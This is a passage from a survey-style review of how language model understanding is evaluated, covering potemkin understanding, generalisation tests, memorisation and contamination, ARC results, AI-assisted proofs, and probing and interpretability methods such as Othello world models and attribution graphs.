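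*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) describes a related failure in a version of RoBERTa, an early relative of today's models. The model could rate "a person breathing" as plausible and "a dentist breathing" as implausible. No simple rule of logic covers such cases, because what is plausible for a general category can be implausible for a member of it. Flying is plausible for a bird, for example, but not for a penguin. Porada expected plausibility to rise and then fall along a chain such as "penguin flies", "bird flies", "animal flies", "organism flies", with a single peak at the level that fits best.

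Scores that zigzag along the chain are a sign of inconsistency. About half of RoBERTa's scores were either higher than both neighbours or lower than both, compared with the two thirds expected for scores in random order. Porada then gave each event the highest score that it or any more general version of it had received. This removed the zigzags and slightly improved the match with human judgments, from 0.66 to 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But it also makes a flying penguin at least as plausible as a flying bird, which is wrong even though the scores are consistent.

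This experiment dates from 2021. Porada mentions later work in which larger models, such as GPT-3.5, sometimes performed above the level of human agreement on the same kind of judgment.

The rest of the thesis is about coreference, when two expressions refer to the same thing. In "The trophy won't go into the suitcase because it is too big", a reader uses plausibility to work out that "it" is the trophy. Language models have nearly solved sets of such puzzles, yet Porada found them less accurate than specialised systems on some pronouns in ordinary text. The datasets also define coreference differently, for example in how they treat "he" and "a doctor" in "He is a doctor". A model's results can conflict because the tests measure different things, which is a problem of construct validity.

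### Correct definitions, incorrect uses

Teachers rely on connections between answers when they set exams. If a student defines a haiku correctly, the teacher doesn't also ask for a hundred haikus. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is reasonable because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question will expose the mistake.

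To state this precisely, they describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S for which the following holds:

if f is in F and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person can answer all the keystone questions about a concept correctly only if they understand it. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers them all correctly but misinterprets the concept. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

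Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human exams are valid tests of models if models can misunderstand a concept in exactly the same ways that people can. Strictly, it would be enough for models to have no additional ways of misunderstanding it. Nobody can list all the ways that people or models could misunderstand a concept, so the researchers looked for potemkins directly.

They used definitions as keystones. Seven models defined 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), nine ideas from game theory (such as Pareto optimality), and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify examples of the concepts, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

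The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. Guessing gives the right classification half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classification so that guessing would score 1. The overall potemkin rate was 0.55 for classification, which means the models misclassified about 28% of the examples, and 0.40 for each of the other tasks. The table shows the error rates without doubling.

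| Model | Classifying | Producing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |

These rates are hard to interpret because Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people for comparison. They instead gave examples of errors that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. An online critique, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, though its author doubts that people would make as many errors as the models.

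Some of these examples are convincing. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. It then failed to name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, although any length between 5 and 9 would work.

Other tasks were much harder. One was to construct a game with nine outcomes, of which a specified number had to be Pareto optimal, sometimes without using any payoff twice. Another was to decide whether the writer of a Reddit post showed "naive cynicism", with the majority view of three psychologists taken as the right answer. Many people who can define these concepts would probably make mistakes on these tasks too. A fair comparison would give people the same tasks and count only those who had defined the concept correctly.

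A single definition may also be too small a keystone, since teachers usually want to see a student apply an idea a few times. The conference version of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* reports a simulation that compares a smaller keystone with a larger one. After a correct definition alone, models classified the next ten examples correctly for 19% of concepts. When the keystone also included four correct classifications, the figure rose to 40%. If errors had been spread evenly over the concepts, a model that misclassified 28% of examples would have got ten in a row right only about 4% of the time. The models therefore probably used some concepts well and others badly, and a longer test helps to show which.

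### The rhyme that GPT-4o rejected

Mancoridis and colleagues' main example is about poetry. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to complete an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no. The researchers say that no human would give this combination of answers, and conclude that models contain conflicting versions of the same concept.

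Queloz and Beckmann reply that there is "not *nothing* behind the facade". GPT-4o could use the rule to explain the scheme and to find the error, but the rule did not control what it wrote. In people, the abilities to explain a task, do it and spot mistakes in it usually go together, and people's explanations usually describe the principles they follow. Queloz and Beckmann call this "cross-capacity integration". They expect less of it in language models, where separate mechanisms may support each ability. They call this idea polyphony, and a later section examines it. We can't tell from the answers alone whether the mechanism needed for writing the rhyme was missing, inactive, misapplied or overridden by others.

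Their reading fits this example better than the image of an empty facade. GPT-4o could have recited the definition from memory, but rejecting "out" and "soft" was a correct use of the concept. People also draft bad rhymes but cross them out before anyone sees them, whereas GPT-4o's first attempt was its answer. Still, someone who wants a poem gets a bad one on either reading, and a model's correct definition remains weak evidence that it can use the concept.

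### Producing an answer and judging it

Mancoridis and colleagues also measured this kind of disagreement directly. They asked a model to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether what it had produced was an example. Their incoherence score is the share of mismatches, doubled so that guessing again scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's two answers conflicted 32% of the time.

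In a second test, models that had answered an MMLU question correctly wrote five related questions. They then wrote answers to these questions, some deliberately wrong, and graded the answers. The grade differed from the expected one in 31% of cases, or 0.62 after doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins, because every mismatch involves a mistake by the model as writer or grader, and mistakes that cancel out go unnoticed. But a mistake could be a slip in arithmetic rather than a misunderstanding of the concept.

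Models that did well on one test did not usually do well on the other, which is a reason to doubt that both tests measure how coherent a model's concepts are. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of the worst scores on the first test (0.61) and the best on the second (0.36), while o3-mini had the best score on the first and a middling one on the second (0.66). Across the nine models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.5, though nine models are too few to establish that the relationship is really negative.

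The online critique points out that models trained to reason at length did better on the first test than comparable models without such training. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.13, where lower is better. This may be because the reasoning models could check a draft before replying.

A gap between how well a model produces answers and how well it judges them isn't always a fault. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and a model that rejects its own bad proof is more useful than one that defends it. *UQ* (2025) found that as models improve, their ability to check answers to hard questions grows faster than their ability to produce them.

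A model may also reasonably give one correct answer a higher probability than another. When asked to name a port, it may be far more likely to write "Rotterdam" than "Whitby", though it would judge both correct. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) therefore works out how a rational agent's probability of giving an answer should relate to its probability of judging that answer correct, and corrects for how common the answer is before comparing the two. It reports that even leading models may give a high probability to an answer they judge incorrect, or a low probability to one they judge correct.

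### Newer models and medical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models on 491 concepts from medicine, finance and other fields. Their tests were of three kinds:

- **Altered questions.** The model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, for example, and then has to answer it.
- **Reasons.** The model writes an answer with sound, incomplete or deliberately flawed reasons, and then judges them.
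- **Categories.** The model lists examples, non-examples or attributes of a concept, and then checks them.

They adjusted each model's rate of agreement with itself, C, for the rate p that guessing would produce:

C_adj = (C − p)/(1 − p)

On a yes-or-no test, where p is 0.5, agreement in 90% of cases gives a score of 0.8. The scores on the category tests were as follows.

| What the model wrote and then checked | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | All ten models |
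|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A valid example | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| An invalid example | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| True attributes | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Wrong attributes | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| True examples | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| A property | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The three GPT-5 models average 0.83, 0.88 and 0.78 in order of release, with no sign of steady improvement. The individual scores have standard errors of around 0.1, so small differences between them mean little. Some of the disagreement may also come from a tendency to say yes. Mistral Large scored 0.64 when it checked its own valid examples but −0.44 when it checked its invalid ones, as one might expect from a model that calls almost anything an example. Mancoridis and Hitzig accept that their tests don't fully separate this tendency from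 inconsistency.

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), three slightly newer models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to work out the rules of an alternative physical world and then restate them in a form they could apply. Together they passed six of 15 trials. Claude failed two of its five trials because it dropped or distorted a rule it had already stated correctly, much as GPT-4o did with the rhyme scheme. Five trials per model are too few to estimate how often this happens.

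Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether more consistent models are safer, using a collection of medical cases in which doctors had confirmed a model's mistake. They measured how often each of the ten models repeated these mistakes. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after the researchers allowed for scores on a medical exam. They estimate that an increase of 0.1 in consistency goes with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake (p = 0.036).

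The comparison covers only ten models, so other differences between them could explain the association. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about that concept. The association also became much weaker when the researchers left out one of their 12 tests, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasons and then judges it. A model that readily accepts incomplete reasons may also leave safety warnings out of its medical advice, so the association may reflect this tendency more than consistency in general. If so, a doctor gains little by asking such a model to check its own advice, because it may miss the same warning again.

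## Generalisation to new kinds of case

A model can be stable and consistent on questions that closely resemble its training data, but a law firm also needs to know how it will handle an unfamiliar kind of contract. Generalisation is success on cases that differ in a specified way from those in training. A claim of generalisation has to specify the difference because some new cases are much less like the training data than others. A sales contract signed yesterday and a lease in Icelandic are both new to the model, but success with the first is only weak evidence that it will succeed with the second.

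For decades, researchers usually shuffled a collection of examples, trained a system on most of them and tested it on the rest. Such a test contains new examples of a familiar kind. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers on generalisation, many of which set harder tests. They describe the difference between training and test data with probabilities. If x is an input and y is the right output, the two sets differ when

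p_test(x, y) ≠ p_train(x, y)

Because p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), this can happen in two ways. The inputs can change, as when the firm takes on clients from a new industry. The right output for the same input can also change, as when a new law alters what counts as late delivery.

Hupkes and colleagues also distinguish six types of generalisation by what is new in the test. The examples here are for the law firm's model.

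| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Combinations | Familiar clauses on price and delay appear together, and the price depends on the delay |
| Grammatical structures | A clause has a sentence structure that was absent from training |
| Tasks | A model trained to find clauses has to draft one |
| Languages | A model trained on English examples of a task has to do it in Japanese |
| Domains | A model trained on contracts has to read emails between the parties |
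| Missing clues | A word that happened to go with the right answer in training no longer does |

A network can succeed at one type of case and fail at very similar ones. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and that neural networks gave no reason to expect this. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni later trained a small network to combine made-up words according to new rules. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) reports that all the rules in its training produced between two and eight words, and that it could not learn a simple copying rule whose output fell outside this range. When rules that produced four words were left out of training, the network did not learn them reliably either, although it had practised with shorter and longer outputs. The network lacked a language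 model's broad training, so the result is more a reason for caution about the test than about today's models.

### Memorised answers

A system that memorises stores its training examples instead of finding what they have in common. Freeborn describes this as a model whose length grows with the amount of data rather than with the complexity of the subject. Test contamination occurs when test questions are in the training data, so that a model can answer them from memory. Suppose that 30% of a test's questions are contaminated, and that a model gets 95% of those right but only 50% of the others. Its score is

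0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.635

The score of 63.5% overstates by 13.5 points how well the model will do on new questions.

The same model can both memorise and generalise. Researchers have extracted word-for-word passages of training text from language models, but Freeborn reports that such passages are very rare in the models' output. People also do both when they learn the multiplication table by heart and use it to multiply numbers they have never seen.

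### Fitting the data perfectly

Statisticians used to expect that a model with too few adjustable values would miss complicated patterns, while a model with enough of them to store every example would fit the noise in the data as well as the pattern and do badly on new cases. By this reasoning, neural networks with millions of weights should mostly have memorised their training examples.

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on pictures with random labels, which could be learned only by memorising which label went with which picture. The networks fitted these labels perfectly. Networks of the same design, trained on the real labels, did well on new pictures. The ability to memorise all the training data therefore did not prevent a network from generalising when the data contained a pattern.

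Later experiments found a curve called double descent. As researchers make a network larger, its error on new cases first falls, then rises until the network is just large enough to fit all the training data, and then falls again. A network at the peak can fit the data in only a few ways, and chance features of the data distort the fit. A larger network can fit the data in many ways, and the usual training methods seem to favour the simpler ones. Some networks also begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data perfectly.

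Researchers also disagree about whether networks only interpolate, handling cases that lie between their training examples, or also extrapolate beyond them. Gary Marcus trained a small network on only even numbers to return whatever number it received. It worked for other even numbers nearby but gave wrong answers for odd ones.

However, "between" is hard to define for inputs described by many numbers. Suppose that each of n training examples consists of d independent numbers. The chance that every number in a new example falls within the range of that number in training is

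((n − 1)/(n + 1))ᵈ

This is about 14% with 1,000 examples of 1,000 numbers each, and less than one in 20,000 with 5,000 numbers each. Randall Balestriero and colleagues used a stricter definition of "between" and concluded that nearly all practical predictions by neural networks are extrapolations. François Chollet had already suggested a different definition in 2019, because the numbers in real data, such as the pixels of a photograph, depend on one another. Photographs therefore occupy a small, structured part of the space of possible images, and a network may only be interpolating within that part. Freeborn thinks both views are probably right, and that networks are poor at going beyond the structured part.

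Freeborn calls these disputes "proxy battles" over understanding. In this view, researchers want to know whether a model has learned something real about its subject, but they have no agreed definition of that, so they argue about memorisation and extrapolation instead. Each dispute concerns part of the question, since someone who understands the tides should not depend on the particular examples they saw and should be able to handle some cases unlike them.

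Neither generalising to new examples nor extrapolating beyond the data is enough to show understanding. A network that recognises cows by the grass behind them generalises to new photographs of cows in fields, but it has learned to detect grass. The rule that high tides come about every 12 hours and 25 minutes extrapolates years beyond the data, but it leaves out the Moon's role in causing them.

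### Familiar tasks with altered rules

A tester can make memorised answers useless by changing the rules of a familiar task. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this for 11 tasks. One was adding two-digit numbers in bases other than 10. Base 9 has no digit 9, so a column that adds to nine becomes 0 with 1 to carry, and 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. The procedure is the same as in base 10, but carrying starts earlier. To check that a model had understood the instruction, the researchers also asked it for the next whole number after a given one. These are the percentages the original GPT-4 got right.

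| Base | Next number | Addition | Addition, told to think step by step | Addition, after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9 but could not reliably add in it. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use often, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer in text. This suggests that much of its skill was specific to familiar cases.

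The last column complicates this conclusion. There are 5,184 pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9, so 16 examples can include only a few of the answers. GPT-4 must already have had most of what it needed to add in base 9, and the examples helped it use this. Wu and colleagues emphasise the gap that remained, but they also accept that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

The other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 correctly predicted a program's output 73.5% of the time in ordinary Python, but only 24.8% of the time in a version that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. When it had to give objects' positions on a map turned upside down, its score fell from 98% to 9%. Google's PaLM-2's score, however, rose from 84% to 91% with the same change, perhaps because of differences in training data.

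An altered task can also be harder in itself. A musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues expect that people would manage the altered tasks given enough time, but they did not test anyone.

Some researchers had found that models do badly at analogies between strings of letters when the alphabet is scrambled. A later paper, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), attributes this to trouble with counting, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar order. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) tested six models on inferring an altered rule from examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" and applying it to 3+3. It found signs that models do this in two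 steps, first adding and then adjusting the result, though two of the six seemed to rely more on copying answers from the examples.

Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, returned to sums in unusual bases, using small models trained to reason at length. By default, the models mostly answered directly, without checking their work. Forcing the reply to begin with a word such as "Okay" made them check and backtrack, and improved their performance by up to 60%. Changing the first word cannot teach a model arithmetic, so some of the failures came from how the models approached the task. These were small models, and the 2023 scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

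### Rules that go on for ever

However many sums a model gets right, there are always longer ones. Saul Kripke, interpreting Ludwig Wittgenstein, turned this into a puzzle about meaning. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Everything they have done fits addition, but it also fits an operation that Kripke called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

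Past answers don't determine whether 68 "plus" 57 should be 125 or 5. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* that no finite test can establish that a model has learned a rule.

Kripke's puzzle is about people too, so it gives no special reason to doubt language models. He answered that a community corrects its members when they apply a rule wrongly. Barman and colleagues reply that a model taking a test faces only a fixed list of answers. That is true of the test, but people or programs that check answers corrected many models during training.

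Their experiments are more informative than the puzzle. They gave models a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, got 90% of the sums right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82% to 0%.

A falling score does not by itself show that a model lacks the rule. If a model has the same small chance of a slip at each digit, a sum seven times as long is like seven short sums in a row. Qwen's score should then fall to

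0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

Its actual score of 39% is not far below this, given that there were only 100 sums of each length. Occasional slips would have lowered Llama's score only to about 25%, so they do not explain its collapse.

However, Qwen wrote out the steps of the procedure correctly for only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums. In the other 66 cases, it probably found the sum by a method it had already learned. This matters if a user wants the model to follow an unfamiliar procedure, but not if they only want the sum.

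Barman and colleagues also used 214 pairs of word problems with the same structure but different stories and numbers. A model had to write a formula for the first problem, such as (a − b − c)d, and then use it to solve the second. When solving the second problem directly, Qwen3-32B scored 91.6% and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 90.2%. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. Testing only direct answers would not have shown this difference.

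With much larger numbers, Qwen3-32B's score fell again, to 43.5%, although its formulas were as good as before. Of the 191 correct formulas it had written, it used 181 correctly with the ordinary numbers but only 90 with the large ones. Many of its errors were therefore in arithmetic that a calculator could do.

### Puzzles with unstated rules

In the tests of altered rules, the model is usually told the new rule. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles so that the solver has to discover it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, and the organisers keep the final test puzzles private, so knowing the solutions to old puzzles is little help.

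*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of this year's competition, which the organisers released on 4 December. The best entry solved 91.25% of the private puzzles in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, compared with 24.03% for last year's winner. Four teams passed 85%. Faisal attributes the progress partly to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt during the test. Such a system can learn from each puzzle's examples before it answers, so its score reflects a language model and a method of adaptation together, or in some cases may owe little to a language model. The entrants also knew the format well, so the competition tested generalisation to new rules within a familiar kind of puzzle.

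The third version, ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, also removes the stated task, so a system has to act to find out what the rules are and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* contrasts these interactive environments with the "passive" puzzles of the first two versions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for that model with the standard test software, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with different software, called a provider adapter. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with an adapter.

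Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores are correct, but they describe different systems. The higher score measures what the model can do at its best, and the lower measures what it can do without the adapter. Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only handle the kinds of task they have seen.

### Invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow a description of a language that nobody speaks. They wrote rules that make correct answers look very unlike ordinary text, and gave no examples of such answers. They ran each prompt 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo, a version of Llama not trained to follow instructions, and Qwen with and without its reasoning mode.

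The first group of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English. The models wrote three kinds of story: an ordinary one, an ordinary one after seeing a list of the rare pairs, and one in a language built from those pairs. If models merely repeat what is in the prompt, the last two should look alike. For each kind, the table shows the median share of a story's letter pairs that came from the list.

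| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, list in the prompt | Story in the invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| Llama | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

All the models except Llama clearly distinguished between seeing the pairs and having to use them. In a second group of tasks, the models had to add an irrelevant verb after every verb. All five chose less similar verbs when the instructions also said that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning.

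The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages that required applying about 15 or more rules at once. In one, the ending "-qw" marks the past in the first language but the future in the second, so copying it gives the wrong tense. In another, the answer consists mostly of numbers and punctuation and contains no character from the prompt. On this second task, Qwen with reasoning typically scored 0.65 for similarity to the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-4o scored 0.06 and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen occasionally produced exactly the right translation.

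The models are unlikely to have memorised their answers. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They conclude that models can form abstractions through the meaning of an instruction, and that this refutes the strong claim that models only reproduce superficial patterns of words. The exact translations are good evidence for this conclusion, but would not persuade Bender and Koller, who count both instructions and answers as form. Zimmerman and colleagues also say that they have not shown humanlike understanding.

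OLMo scores 87.6% on GSM8K and 85.6% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, yet it made no detectable progress on the harder translation. Zimmerman and colleagues say their tasks may measure a different ability, but they think it more likely that at least some standard benchmarks do not measure what people think they measure.

The comparison with IFEval supports them best, since both tests are about following instructions. The comparison with GSM8K is weaker, because a child can be good at word problems and bad at codes. Their results also suggest that models struggle when they cannot use familiar words and symbols, so models may do badly on the test despite having the ability. Testing people on the same translations would have provided a useful comparison.

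### Proofs that nobody had written

Research mathematics also avoids contamination, because the training data cannot contain a complete proof that nobody has found. In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps. Theorists had assumed that no method could lower the exponent below 2 by any fixed amount, and used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard.

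The new method has an exponent of 1.9992. All else being equal, this saves less than 2% of the steps even for a billion numbers, but it proves the assumption false. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note on the paper that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and that the two authors then simplified and strengthened it. The model could not have found this proof in its training text, where experts mostly assumed the opposite. The model's proof also contained reasoning that people could follow and improve, not just a correct answer.

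A month earlier, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the speeds in these equations become infinite. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had a valuable hint about where to look, which makes this a less clear example of generalisation than 3SUM.

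The models could not have produced these proofs by retrieving a stored answer, though they may have recombined known techniques. Human mathematicians work that way too, and choosing which techniques to combine is much of the difficulty. The 3SUM proof counts against the claim that language models can only repeat what people have written.

How evenly the ability extends is a separate question. The OpenAI agents worked for a total of 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. If a single attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

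1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a thousand, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include a success, but a single attempt will nearly always fail. The agents built on one another's work, so this formula does not describe them exactly, but it does show that a proof found by a huge search, with a computer rejecting the failures, is weak evidence about what one model will do on one try. Companies are also more likely to announce the problems their models solve than the ones their models fail to solve.

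Nguyen uses the term "jagged intelligence" for systems that solve research problems and also make elementary mistakes, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Older models made that mistake, but newer models' abilities are still uneven. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on everyday work tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its index of general capability. One likely reason for the unevenness is that mathematicians can check a proof line by line, which helps in training a model and in searching for an answer, whereas much office work has no such check.

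## What goes on inside the model

A benchmark score records what a model answered, but some accounts of understanding also require the model to have and use an internal representation of the subject. Researchers can look for one directly by recording every number the model computes, changing some of them and running the model again. Nobody can do this as completely with a human brain.

### Reading a property off the internal states

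A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off a model's internal states. To find out whether a model's states distinguish nouns from verbs, a researcher would:

1. run the model on sentences in which people have already marked each word's part of speech;
2. record the model's vector for each word at one layer;
3. train a probe to predict the part of speech from most of these vectors, leaving the model itself unchanged;
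4. measure the probe's accuracy on the rest.

The simplest probe is linear. It gives each possible label c a score from the vector h, using learned weights w and a constant b, and picks the label with the highest score:

score(c) = w_c · h + b_c

High accuracy shows that the vectors contain enough information to work out the label, but the probe may be doing the work. Suppose that 95% of the test words also appeared in the probe's training sentences, and that each has its usual part of speech 97% of the time. A probe that had memorised every word's usual label, and guessed at new words, would be right about 95% of the time:

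0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.95

It would need nothing from the vectors except which word it was dealing with.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. In a control task, each word gets a random label that it keeps in every sentence, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. They define selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

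The memorising probe would score about 97.5% on the control task, because each word always has the same random label, so its selectivity would be slightly below zero. A probe that relied on how the model encodes grammar, and could not memorise words, might score 95% on the real task and 50% on the control task, giving it a selectivity of 45 points.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using 45 parts of speech.

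| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real labels. But the second could also learn nearly all the random ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo.

Control tasks also have faults. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the task unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control scores fell substantially when the model's weights were random, so these scores depend on the model as well as the probe. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still uses Hewitt and Liang's definition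 of selectivity, but treats a low value as inconclusive rather than as proof that the property is missing.

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, a researcher has to intervene. One way is to push the vector in a direction v that stands for a different label, with some strength α, and let the model continue:

h′ = h + αv

If the output changes to fit the new label, and a push of the same size in a random direction does not have this effect, the model was probably using the information.

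Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about which inks the printer had. Someone navigating with the map uses only the information about the streets. For Yetman, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A probe tests only the first condition, whether the state carries the information.

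### The board inside an Othello model

The experiment that started this line of work used the board game Othello. Players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it traps. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves. The lists did not include the colour of the disc on each square, which changes throughout the game.

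Probes could nevertheless read the position of the discs from the network's internal states. Li and colleagues then edited those states to represent a different position, and the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Yiling Wu, 2026) reports that this worked even for positions that cannot arise in ordinary play. The network could not have memorised which moves follow such positions, so these cases are good evidence that it was using a representation of the board.

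A "world model" is an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and how it changes. The AI researcher Andrew Ng concluded that language models build world models and that they understand the world to some extent. Li declined to infer understanding from the result.

The edits are much stronger evidence than correct predictions would have been. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column holds 1,000. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

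Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. They checked whether a model allows the same continuations after two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and different continuations after two lists that lead to different positions. They applied both tests to Li's two Othello networks. The one trained on artificial games did well and the one trained on championship games did badly, although earlier methods had rated them about equally. When the researchers forced unexpected moves, the championship network failed immediately. Expert players avoid most legal moves, which may be why the network learned less about the rules from their games.

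### A diagnosis in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Someone who trains a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a method without this restriction to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The researchers instead looked for features. A feature is a direction in a model's internal states that stands for some property. The method has four steps:

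1. Train a replacement for part of the model, with 30 million units that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable feature.
2. For a single prompt, calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
3. Discard the weak contributions and group features with related meanings. The resulting diagram is an attribution graph.
4. Suppress or add features in the original model, and check that its answer changes as the graph predicts.

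The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement, which only approximates the model.

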